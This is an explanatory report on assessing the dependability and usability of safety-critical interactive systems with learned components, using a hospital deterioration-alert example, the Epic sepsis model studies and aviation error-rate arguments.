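# Assessing the dependability and usability of interactive critical systems with machine-learning components

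## Interactive critical systems and what a learned component changes

An interactive critical system is a system that people operate through a user interface and whose failure can cause death, injury or very large loss. Examples include aircraft cockpits, nuclear control rooms, air traffic control positions and many hospital displays. Engineers have traditionally specified what each part should do and then built it to match. Some of these systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Briand, 2022) lists aerospace, cars and health care among the fields where such components are increasingly part of safety-critical systems.

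A learned component can produce a wrong output that looks exactly like a correct one. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on what the interface shows and what the user does next. Dependability engineers study how often and how badly a system fails, while usability specialists study whether people can do their work with it.

In an invented example, a screen at the nurses' station of a hospital ward lists the patients with their latest vital signs. For each patient and each shift, a model trained on old patient records estimates the risk of deterioration, defined here as needing urgent medical help before the shift ends. If the estimate crosses a threshold, an alert appears beside the patient's name, and a nurse decides whether to go to the bedside. If the estimate does not cross the threshold, the row looks normal.

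### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary for dependability comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, including people, and the service a system delivers as its behaviour as its user perceives it. A failure occurs when that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state, internal or visible to the user, that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Many errors never cause a failure, since the system may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or a redundant part may compensate for it.

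Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because one part's failure is an external fault for the part that depends on it. Suppose the fault is that the ward model's training records contained few very old patients. For a 91-year-old woman with an infection and no fever, the model computes a risk far below the true one, which is the error, and raises no flag, which is the component's failure. The display receives no flag and draws a normal row, so its service to the nurse has also failed. This scheme treats the nurse as another system that receives a service, so if she stays away from the bedside, the chain extends by one link. Describing a nurse this way is slightly odd, but it lets a single analysis run from the training data to the patient.

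Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops delivering any service, such as a networked computer that sends no more messages, and "unsignaled failure" for a failure that comes without a warning. Unsignaled failures are the main worry with learned components, and "silent failure" is the natural name for them. In this sense, a silent failure is a wrong or missing output with nothing on the interface to show the error. The old woman's normal-looking row is an example, although the display kept working.

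The same paper gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Under the newer one, a system is dependable if it avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The newer definition suits learned components better because it allows for some failures and limits their frequency and severity.

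Under this heading Avižienis and colleagues gather five attributes:

- availability: the system is ready to work correctly when someone needs it;
- reliability: once it is working correctly, it goes on doing so;
- safety: it does no catastrophic harm to its users or their surroundings;
- integrity: nothing alters it in ways it should not be altered;
- maintainability: engineers can change it and repair it.

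Safety and reliability are different attributes, though people often confuse them. An infusion pump that stops and sounds an alarm whenever it detects a slight problem with its flow sensor is unreliable because it keeps interrupting treatment, but it may be quite safe if a nurse is always near enough to take over. A pump that runs for years without stopping but once delivers ten times the intended dose and kills a patient is unsafe, despite its excellent reliability record. The attributes can also conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues note of availability and safety. For example, every precautionary stop makes the pump less available.

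Engineers have four means of achieving dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults from entering the system, for instance through careful design rules. Fault removal finds and corrects those that still enter. Fault tolerance keeps the remaining faults from causing a service failure. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are left and what their effects are likely to be. Prevention and tolerance are meant to make the service trustworthy, while removal and forecasting are meant to justify confidence that it is. A hospital needs both, because its ward displays must be good enough and its safety officer must have a way of knowing that they are.

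### Usability is an outcome

The international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. Efficiency is the resources they spend, such as time and effort, in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

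Satisfaction is thus only one part of usability and cannot stand in for the rest. Nurses might give the ward display top marks on a questionnaire while reaching fewer deteriorating patients in time than they did with paper charts. The display would score well on satisfaction and badly on effectiveness. This is a hazard for a system that sometimes makes errors without any visible sign, because users' satisfaction ratings will not reflect errors they do not notice.

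ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same ward display may be usable for an experienced day team and hardly usable for an agency nurse at four in the morning. A usability claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the users, their goals and the setting. Dependability engineers similarly state failure rates for an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in real use.

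The standard's definition of use error fits learned components less well. A use error is a user's action or lack of action that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO excludes system malfunctions. The nurse who did not visit the woman of 91 took no action, and the result was not what anyone expected, so the case looks like a use error unless the model malfunctioned. But a model sold with a declared miss rate of one in five has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense when it misses someone. Neither category fits well, and anyone who has to choose one for an incident report will probably blame either the nurse or the software for a result they produced together.

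### The layers of an interactive system, and where learning enters

Several layers of software lie between a user's hand and the change on the screen. *Toward dependable interactive systems* (Fayollas, 2016) gives the example of a pilot who engages an airliner's autopilot by clicking a button on a cockpit screen. The cursor device turns the hand's movement into signals, and the display system works out which button lies under the cursor. The display system then sends an event to the autopilot application, which acts on it and sends back an instruction to change the button's picture, so the pilot can see that the autopilot is on. A dialogue layer holds the rules about what the user may do at each moment. For example, clicking a disabled button has no effect.

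Automation at these layers is much older than machine learning. *Engineering Interactive Systems Embedding AI Technologies* (Dix, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) cites mouse acceleration in the device driver, the bubble cursor (a pointer whose active area grows to reach the nearest target) among interaction techniques, and the spam filter in an e-mail program. A learned component can replace such automation at any layer, as the table illustrates.

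| Layer | What it does | Conventional automation | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input device | Turns movement or sound into signals | Mouse acceleration | Trained noise filter for an eye tracker |
| Interaction technique | Turns signals into an intended action | Bubble cursor | Gesture, handwriting or speech recognition |
| Dialogue | Settles which actions are open next | Greyed-out buttons | Conversational assistant that picks the next question |
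| Application | Computes the content | Fixed alarm limits | Recommendation, risk prediction |
| Display | Presents the content | Layout templates | Generated summary or layout |

The layer that contains a learned component affects whether anyone notices its mistakes. If a gesture recogniser mistakes a swipe for a tap, the user usually notices at once because she knows what she meant to do. She can't check a recommendation or a risk estimate this way, because she consulted the system for an answer she didn't have. Omissions in generated text are also hard to notice, because a fluent summary of a patient's record reads just as well with one allergy left out. The ward model sits in the application layer, where its errors are hard for users to notice.

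### Two disciplines that worked apart

The founding documents of dependability and usability each mention the other field's subject but leave its treatment to others. Avižienis and colleagues list usability among the properties that affect dependability, but declare a detailed treatment beyond their scope. They also call human-machine interaction, including user interfaces, a challenge that is becoming very critical. ISO treats usability and avoidance of harm as separate outcomes of use. An engineer could follow either text faithfully without measuring how an unreliable component affects the person using it.

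Differences in working habits and training also kept the fields apart. Interface designers build a rough version, watch where people struggle, change it and try again. In *Tuning an HCI Curriculum for Master Students to Address Interactive Critical Systems*, Galindo, Martinie de Almeida and colleagues (2013) contrast this fast production of easily modified prototypes with the demands of critical systems, which need methods that others can verify, design choices that auditors can trace, and support for certification. When every requirement must have a documented link to code and tests, developers must revisit part of that record for each improvement that a usability trial suggests. Galindo and colleagues also observe that introductory courses in human-computer interaction rarely exceed 40 hours, which is enough to learn to cooperate with a specialist but not to become one.

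Fayollas reported in 2016 that designers of the Airbus A380 cockpit had limited interactivity to non-critical functions. She asked how to make interactive software dependable enough to command critical functions, since it is cheaper, easier to change and better in operation than the alternative.

Much of the effort to join the fields has come from Toulouse, which has a large aerospace industry, a laboratory for dependable computing (LAAS-CNRS, where Laprie worked) and a research group on interactive critical systems at the computer science institute IRIT. Fayollas belonged to both the laboratory and the group. The university's master's programme in human-computer interaction, which began in 2000, later divided its teaching units into a common core, a part on critical systems and a part on consumer products. *Accounting for Organisational faults in Task Model Based Systematic Analysis*, by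 Fayollas, Martinie and colleagues, combines risk analysis and fault tolerance with task models, which are structured descriptions of what users perceive, decide and do. It starts from the claim that an interactive system is only as dependable as its weakest component, and that this is usually the user interface. *Task Model-Based Systematic Analysis of Both System Failures and Human Errors* opens with the same claim and adapts a standard engineering table of failure modes to cover human errors too. Both papers assume the claim rather than measure it. It is plausible for a cockpit whose flight-control computers have been scrutinised for decades, but less obviously true when a learned component behind the interface could be the weakest part instead.

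Learned components reached the joint agenda through a series of workshops at EICS, the Association for Computing Machinery's yearly symposium on engineering interactive computing systems. The first took place in Swansea in June 2023, with Philippe Palanque of the Toulouse group among its organisers. Its stated focus was usability and user experience, and it mentioned dependability and safety only in a parenthesis in one objective. *Engineering Interactive Computer Systems. EICS 2023 International Workshops* (Harrison, Martinie et al., 2024) contains revised papers from that year's workshops and doctoral consortium, 17 out of 33 submissions. Six are from the workshop on AI, according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Their topics include car parking, an assistive robot arm and styles of explanation. One paper concerns tests on inputs unlike the training data, which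 is in effect a dependability question.

A second edition of the workshop followed in 2024 (Dix, Luyten and colleagues, 2024, *Second Workshop on Engineering Interactive Systems Embedding AI Technologies*). By the third, the abstract called for contributions on resilience, dependability, reliability or performance (Barricelli, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *Engineering Interactive Systems Embedding AI Technologies (3rd workshop on)*). The call for the fourth, held on 30 June 2026, added safety and security, according to EICS's *Accepted Workshops*, and Fayollas joined the organisers.

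These are calls for papers, so they show what organisers want rather than what the field has achieved. Barricelli and colleagues themselves remark that reliability "remains very low", at about 80% accuracy on simple datasets and much less in some domains such as food allergies. The remark conflates accuracy with reliability, which is notable for a workshop that has dependability among its aims. Accuracy on a dataset is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of examples, whereas reliability is continuity of correct service in use. Reliability can be inferred from accuracy only if the dataset resembles the operational profile. Little can be inferred about any particular system from a figure of 80% without a named task, and in 2026 that figure would badly understate the accuracy of many systems.

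Some work on dependable AI still omits usability. GSTF's *DAIES 2026 Program Now Available* (2026) announces a workshop on dependable AI in embedded systems, to be held on 22 September 2026 at SafeComp, the main European conference on computer safety. It lists safety, reliability, availability and security as the workshop's attributes of interest, but not usability.

### What learning changes

Conventional dependability work relies on a specification. Engineers can base their safety analysis on a formal model of each part, and these models can be very detailed. Fayollas describes a single cockpit push-button as a Petri net, a diagram of states and the events that connect them, with 35 places and 20 transitions. The aim is a complete and unambiguous description whose properties analysts can check. Nobody can write such a description for the ward model. If clinicians could list the exact conditions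 under which a patient will deteriorate, the hospital would program the list and would not need to train a model. The old records take the place of the missing specification, but they cover only the cases that happened to be recorded.

Engineers can still specify which patients the model is for, which measurements it receives and how recent these must be. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness*, spread the conditions for trust over the whole engineering process, from specifying the domain and preparing the data to evaluation and deployment. But the specification does not give the correct answer for each input. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a service may fail either because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the system's function badly. For a single prediction by a learned component, there is often no specification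 to break, so someone has to judge the output against the system's purpose, and people may disagree.

Errors also become part of normal operation. In a talk to the International Federation for Information Processing's working group on dependable computing, Bondavalli (2024) pointed out that even effectively trained classifiers make harmful mistakes, because no perfect boundary between the classes exists in a complex environment. He recommended treating the classifier as one fallible component of a system and controlling how it fails, instead of pursuing perfect accuracy. Conventional software has residual defects too, but its developers treat each one they find as something to fix. Developers of a learned component deploy it knowing that some of its outputs will be wrong, without knowing which.

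For the ward display, each patient-shift (one patient over one shift) counts as one demand, an occasion on which the system has to advise. The patient deteriorates in 20 of 1,000 patient-shifts. The model flags 16 of those 20, and it also flags 98 of the 980 in which the patient stays well.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
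| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model thus catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and raises a false alert for 10% of those who do not. For the nurse, only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are true, so about six in seven bedside checks find a patient who is fine. The 4 missed patients, a fifth of those the display exists to find, are silent failures because they appear among the 886 normal-looking rows. A normal row is still informative, since only about one in 220 hides a deteriorating patient, compared with one in 50 patients on the ward as a whole.

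On a ward of 25 beds with three shifts a day, 1,000 patient-shifts pass in about 13 days. Even with the software working as its makers intended, the nurses would see eight or nine alerts a day, roughly one of them true, and a silent miss would occur every three or four days.

These figures apply only to the patients they were measured on. If the hospital moved the display to a ward with milder cases, perhaps only 10 patients in 1,000 would deteriorate. If the model still caught 80% of them and raised false alerts for 10% of the others, it would produce 8 true alerts and 99 false ones. The share of alerts that were true would fall from 14% to about 7%, even though the code had not changed. In practice, the 80% and the 10% would probably change too, because different patients give different inputs, and nothing in the display would show this.

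Retraining a model counts as maintenance for Avižienis and colleagues, who include every modification during use. They treat maintenance as a development process, so it can introduce new faults while removing old ones. An engineer can often confine a repair in conventional software to a few lines and test what depends on them, but training on new records may change the model's answer for any patient. If the old version caught 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients, a new version could catch 17 by finding three of the other four but missing two that the old one caught. Those two patients would now get a normal row. What a nurse has learned over a year with the old version about which alerts to take seriously may also not hold for the new one.

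## What counts as a failure of a learned component

The ward model's 4 misses and 98 false alerts count as failures only because the hospital later compared its outputs with a record of which patients deteriorated. Without a complete specification to check against, engineers must instead use labelled data, a stated requirement, or the hazards that a wrong output might contribute to. The output for a patient can be a failure by one of these standards but not by another.

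### Labels, requirements and hazards

By one standard, a learned component fails whenever its output differs from the label, which is the answer somebody attached to the input for training or testing. Such failures are easy to count, and most published accuracy figures come from these counts. But *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, warns that the "correct" prediction is often unclear.

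Suppose a ward defines deterioration as needing urgent medical help. A patient's blood pressure drops at four in the morning, a doctor gives him fluids, and he is better by breakfast. One consultant reads the record and concludes that he deteriorated, but another thinks the fluids could have waited for the morning round, so the label depends on which consultant the hospital asked. If 20 patients are counted as having deteriorated, consultants disagree about 4 of them, and the model flagged 1 of those 4 and 15 of the other 16, then it caught 16 of 20 (80%) including the disputed cases and 15 of 16 (94%) excluding them.

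A successful alert can be labelled as a false alarm. When a nurse responds early and her care keeps the patient well, the record shows an alert for someone who did not deteriorate, just as it would if the alert had been false.

Stated requirements usually limit rates, so they avoid arguments about single patients. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system that looks for intruding drones. The system must classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in two of its three zones and 80% in the third, with fewer than 20% false alarms. In the third zone it must also answer within 50 milliseconds. Engineers can check all of this, but a requirement can itself be wrong. The paper also requires a "non missed UAV rate of less than 20%" (a UAV is an unmanned aircraft). Read literally, this means the detector must miss more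 than 80% of drones. Belcaid and colleagues obviously mean a miss rate below 20%, but a reader can only tell by considering the requirement's purpose.

A component can also meet a sensible requirement and still be dangerous. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a train's obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Its developers could add a separate requirement for detecting wheelchair users, but only if someone had thought of that case.

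Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft braking system whose camera looks for No Entry signs during taxiing. He draws a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an unwanted event, and includes the sign detector's misses alongside hardware failures. A wrong output then matters to the extent that it can lead to that event. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make a similar distinction for traffic lights, where reading red as green is critical to safety but reading green as red only affects performance.

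For the man with low blood pressure, a hazard analyst would ask whether a normal row could have delayed help that he needed. The two consultants might agree about that even though they disagree about the word "urgent". The analyst has to count outputs that could foreseeably lead to harm, even if they didn't. Otherwise, the model's record would depend on chance events, such as a nurse looking in on him to change a drip. This standard tends to understate false alarms, because a single one rarely hurts anybody, but after a few hundred, nurses may learn to ignore the alerts.

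A hospital would probably do best to combine the three, using the hazards to identify which outputs matter, the requirements to set a limit for each, and the labels to measure the result. It should report disputed cases separately and give the result as a range, such as "between 80% and 94%, depending on four disputed patients", because it doesn't know the exact figure.

### What the rest of the system receives

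Under any standard, failures differ in what reaches the display and the user. The examples below assume that the ward display also updates its estimates during the shift and writes summaries.

| Failure | What the rest of the system receives | Example on the ward display |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Nothing, where there should be a detection | A normal row for a patient about to deteriorate |
| False alarm | A detection with nothing behind it | An alert for a patient who is fine |
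| Wrong value | A number or category that is off | A heart rate of 70 read from a trace that shows 140 |
| Wrong confidence | An answer with misleading certainty | "95% sure" on estimates that are right 70% of the time |
| Late output | A correct answer after the time to use it | An alert when the doctor is already at the bedside |
| Flicker | An output that jumps between values | An alert that comes and goes every few minutes |
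| Fabrication | Fluent text with invented content | A summary that mentions a scan nobody did |

Abstention, a declared refusal to answer, is not in the table because the rest of the system then knows that it has no answer.

A miss is different from a loss of function. When a function is lost, some equipment has stopped working, and a self-test may well find the fault. A miss can occur while the detector, the braking controller and the warning system are all operational, so a self-test would find nothing. Pai corrects an earlier safety analysis of the same braking system for treating a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alert.

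A learned component can give a right answer with the wrong confidence. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 deteriorate. A model that doubled every risk would still rank the patients correctly, but it would badly mislead a nurse who took its numbers at face value. Good calibration holds only on average, and *Planning for Mistakes* points out that even highly confident predictions can be wrong.

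Flicker is hard to see in any single output. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) illustrate it with a model whose output should stay within a permitted band around a straight line. At one point the output leaves the band, which a check on the current value can detect. Later it begins to oscillate, which they regard as a possible precursor of failure. Each value might pass on its own, so detecting the oscillation requires comparing several successive values.

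The failure rate for fabricated text depends on whether we count statements or whole summaries. Suppose one statement in 100 is invented, and a patient summary contains 20 statements. If the inventions are independent, about 18% of the summaries that nurses read contain at least one. A supplier that counted statements could still truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

### Causes

The same kind of failure can have different causes, which need different repairs. Unfamiliar input is probably the best-known cause. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train's detector that recognises adults on the track but not children or unicyclists, because its training data included neither. Gaps in the data can be less obvious. In the drone project, Belcaid and colleagues found that 70% of the objects in their original images lay in a narrow area at the centre. A network could have learned to associate drones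 with that position and missed those entering from the side, so the team generated images with drones elsewhere.

Some unfamiliar inputs should never reach a component because they fall outside its operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers intend it. For example, a drone detector can mistake distant aeroplanes for small drones, so Belcaid and colleagues suggest forbidding its installation near airports to make such confusions rare. If somebody installs it beside a runway, the resulting mistakes should hardly count as failures of the network. Pai argues more broadly that failures on perturbed or abnormal inputs generally stem from an inadequate definition of the domain and of how often each input occurs in it. Developers can benefit from defining the domain this carefully, although they cannot list every unusual input that a camera will capture.

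Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer. For example, the ward might buy blood-pressure cuffs that read slightly higher, or a new drug might change which patients deteriorate. The model's predictions then get worse even though the model itself hasn't changed. Pai therefore ties any failure probability to a period over which the inputs can be expected to stay stable.

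A component trained on incorrect labels learns to give wrong answers. If the same clerks labelled the training and test records with the same misunderstanding, the model will reproduce their mistake and the test will score it as correct.

The remaining causes are deliberate. An attacker can craft an input that the model gets wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a sticker on a platform that a train's detector keeps mistaking for an obstacle. Someone with access to the training records can also poison them, for example by relabelling every deteriorating patient on a certain drug as "well", so that the model learns to ignore such patients. Accuracy on ordinary test data is weak evidence of how a model will perform under either attack, because an attacker can present the bad input as often as they like, and a test without patients on that drug would not reveal the poisoning.

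### The probability of failure in use

All these failures occur on some inputs and not on others, so their frequency depends on which inputs arrive. For one demand, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. Here p(x) is the probability of meeting x in use, as given by the operational profile, and f(x) is the chance that the component fails on it. Dong and colleagues use this measure for classifiers under the name "probability of misclassification per random input", with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. They present it as an extension of the probability of failure on demand, a conventional measure of reliability.

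For a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, Pai sets f(x) to 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. On the ward, f(x) must also be able to take values between 0 and 1, because two patients may have identical vital signs and only one of them deteriorate. The model gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Suppose that 20 patients deteriorate in 1,000 patient-shifts. Of these, 16 are under 80, and the model misses 2 of them (12.5%). The other 4 are over 80, and it misses 2 of them (50%). The probability of a miss per demand is 0.016 × 0.125 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.004, which matches the 4 in 1,000 in the original table. A geriatric ward with the same number of deteriorating patients might have 4 under 80 and 16 over. The probability of a miss would then be 0.004 × 0.125 + 0.016 × 0.5 = 0.0085. The model would miss more than twice as many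 patients, although its chance of missing a deteriorating patient in either age group has not changed.

Each kind of failure needs a separate total. If the hospital added misses and false alerts together, the ward model would fail on 102 demands in 1,000. A model that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would fail only on the 20 patients it missed and so would score about five times better.

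### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in hospital. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict it, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test by researchers at the University of Michigan. They studied 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 7% involved sepsis.

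Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 63%, against the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 50%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two county emergency departments, cites earlier findings that, among admitted patients at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of those with sepsis and 12% of its alerts were true.

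The Michigan researchers judged the model differently from Epic, so the gap between their figures can't be put down to different patients alone. They left out scores that identified sepsis only after a clinician had intervened, so the model got no credit for late outputs. They also disagreed with Epic about the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" but defines sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model could therefore meet one definition of success and fail another on the same patient.

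Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence about the effect of the population. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Rarer illness alone lowers the share of true alerts, as in the earlier example of the milder ward, but does not change the AUC. A lower AUC means the model separates sick patients from well ones less successfully, which suggests that the hospitals differ in the kinds of patients they treat. The 2026 review *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies covering 922,754 cases and finds an average AUC of 0.65. Its index of variation between results is 99.7%, meaning that chance explains almost none of the differences. With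 samples this large, though, even modest differences would bring the index close to 100%.

Epic has since released a second version, which appears to be considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false.

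The result also depends on what counts as a demand. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, evaluates the second version with either each hospitalization or each prediction as one demand. Per hospitalization, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were true. Per prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of true alerts to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The model has many chances to flag a patient during a stay, but staff receive its predictions one at a time. The figures per hospitalization are therefore closer to what matters for the patient, while those per prediction are closer to the nurse's workload. A supplier who gives only one set should at least say which.

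### Does a 1% error rate rule out aviation?

Aviation has the strictest targets, and there is a simple argument that learned components can never meet them:

1. A learned component is wrong on about 1% of its inputs.
2. It handles thousands of inputs an hour, so it is wrong many times an hour.
3. Any wrong output can cause a catastrophe.
4. Aviation tolerates a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
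5. Therefore no such component is acceptable in an aircraft.

A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 images an hour, so a 1% error rate means 360 errors an hour. If every error could destroy the aircraft, the component would exceed the target by a factor of 360 billion. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on the subject, says people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while those working on safety-critical systems want errors of 10⁻⁹. Accuracy is a rate per input, while aviation targets are usually rates per flight hour, so converting one into the other requires a model of how wrong outputs cause harm. The third premise has to supply that model.

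Kaakai and Raffi accept something close to the first premise. Exceeding 99% accuracy proved difficult in most of the published results they consider. They reject the third premise because designers of critical systems eliminate single points of failure, which are parts that can bring down the whole system by failing alone. Without such parts, one wrong prediction cannot directly cause a catastrophe. Kaakai and Raffi worry instead about persistent failures, in which the model stays wrong long enough that something else could also fail.

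This is a good reply for an aircraft whose designers have done that work, but not necessarily for other systems. On the ward, a single miss may harm a patient if nobody has another reason to visit her.

Persistent errors can cause far more harm than isolated ones, even at the same error rate. Suppose the component is wrong on 1% of images, and the aircraft can tolerate four errors in a row but a fifth causes harm. If errors are independent, the chance that the component is wrong on any given five consecutive images is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. With 36,000 five-image windows an hour, that makes 0.0000036 harmful windows an hour, or one in about 32 years of continuous operation. If each error is instead followed by another 90% of the time, the chance for a given window rises to 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066, which gives 236 harmful windows an hour.

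| | Independent errors | Error repeats 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images per hour | 360 | 360 |
| Windows of five wrong images per hour | 0.0000036 | 236 |
| Separate runs of five or more per hour | 0.0000036 | about 24 |

Because the windows overlap, one long run of errors contains several of them. Even counting each run only once, there would be a run every two and a half minutes. Both components would score the same 99% in a test on unrelated images.

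The second case is more realistic because images a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, and a fixed model gives the same answer to the same input. A detector that cannot recognise wheelchair users will keep missing one for as long as that person is in view.

Even with independent errors, the aircraft misses the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of 3,600. To meet it, the aircraft would have to tolerate six wrong images in a row. With persistent errors, it would have to tolerate 253, or about 25 seconds without a correct image.

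Kaakai and Raffi propose to catch persistent failures with a monitor that checks the present output, the recent past and the near future. Their results cover only the present, leaving untested the checks across time, which bear most directly on persistent failures. In a Renault factory, where a model inspects photographs of welds, their monitor looked for images too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught between 90% and 100% of the bad images, depending on the image defect, while 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. These figures measure how well the monitor recognises poor images, but not how often it catches the model's mistakes.

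Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022), in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, are closer to accepting the conclusion, at least for the models of that time. Working through one example from the railways and one from the car industry, they find performance far below what the safety objectives require. They then describe and question several ways to reduce the error rate:

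- model diversification, which combines different models;
- monitoring;
- a reject option, which lets the component decline to answer;
- conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate;
- temporal redundancy, which combines outputs over time.

Persistent errors are a problem for temporal redundancy because the component repeats the mistake on later images. Diversification has a similar weakness because, as *Planning for Mistakes* notes, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Ledinot and Quere (2024) want to lower the error rate itself and set one error in 100,000 inferences as a minimum goal. At 10 images a second, the component would still get one image wrong about every three hours, so the surrounding system would have to handle the remaining errors.

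The fourth premise also needs qualifying, because aviation's targets depend on the severity of the failure. Pai's braking system is an extra safeguard for pilots who are already supposed to look for No Entry signs, so the loss or malfunction of its alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this limit among the system's parts, allows for two signs per flight, and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi, or one in 5,000 taxis.

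The detector gets 12 images in which to find a sign and fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of failure. A miss rate of about 12.4% per image would just meet the limit, and he sets the requirement at 10%. At that rate, the detector would fail on about one sign in 20,000. A component that misses the sign in one image in ten can therefore meet a real, though modest, aviation target.

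The result depends heavily on successive images being independent. A detector might recognise nine out of ten signs in every image of them and never recognise the tenth, perhaps because its paint is faded. This detector also misses the sign in 10% of images, but it fails to report one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He defends the assumption as a way to set requirements, and says engineers must verify the finished component with data that are not independent, against both the per-taxi and per-image limits.

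## How a component's failure reaches the screen and the user's action

Pai's calculation goes only as far as the detector's failure to report a sign. Whether the aircraft then turns onto the wrong taxiway depends on what the cockpit shows and what the pilots do. To trace a failure that far, an analyst follows a chain from the component's output to the displayed state, then to the user's perception, decision and action, and then to the hazard, a situation that can lead to harm.

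The nurse sees that the 91-year-old woman's row looks normal and decides to carry on with the drug round. The hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody is treating. This sequence can still stop at any step, for instance if the woman's daughter fetches the nurse.

### Failures change type on the way

A component's failure rarely reaches the user in its original form. Suppose the ward display raises an alert when a patient's estimated risk passes 20%. If the patient's risk is 35% but the model computes 15%, the error reaches the nurse as a missing alert. An error of the same size in the other direction, from 35% to 55%, does not change what the nurse sees.

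A risk estimate that flickers around the alert threshold can delay an alert or prevent it. Suppose the estimate updates every five minutes, and the display alerts the nurses only after three high estimates in a row, to spare them alerts that come and go. If the risk stays high, the alert appears ten minutes after the first high estimate. If every third estimate dips below the threshold, the alert never appears. If the dips stop after the second one, the alert appears 40 minutes after the first high estimate, half an hour late.

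The display can also mislead when the model works correctly. A calibrated estimate of 21% means that about four in five such patients will stay well. If the display draws the same red bell for 21% as for 90%, the nurse sees a weak guess presented as a fact. Similarly, a generated summary can drop uncertainty by changing "possible pneumonia" in the notes to "pneumonia".

Safety engineers have notations for recording these changes. In the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (FPTN), each part of the system has a box that lists the types of failure that can arrive, the types that can leave, and logical formulas connecting them. A later relative, the Failure Propagation and Transformation Calculus (FPTC), replaces the formulas with short rules that a program can follow through a whole design. A part may create a failure, pass it on, change its type or absorb it. In simplified form,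 the rules for the ward display might look like this:

| Part | What arrives | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Correct readings | Risk too low, risk too high, or risk that jumps about |
| Threshold | Risk too low | Missing alert, or no failure if no alert was due |
| Threshold | Risk too high | False alert, or no failure if an alert was due anyway |
| Threshold | Risk that jumps about | Flickering alert |
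| Three-in-a-row filter | Flickering alert | Late alert or missing alert |
| Three-in-a-row filter | False alert lasting one or two updates | No failure |
| Display | Missing alert | Normal row |
| Nurse | Normal row | No visit |

An analyst can trace "risk too low" forward to a missing alert, a row that looks normal and no visit. Working backwards from "no visit" is often more useful because it leads to two possible causes, an estimate that is too low and one that fluctuates, which need different fixes.

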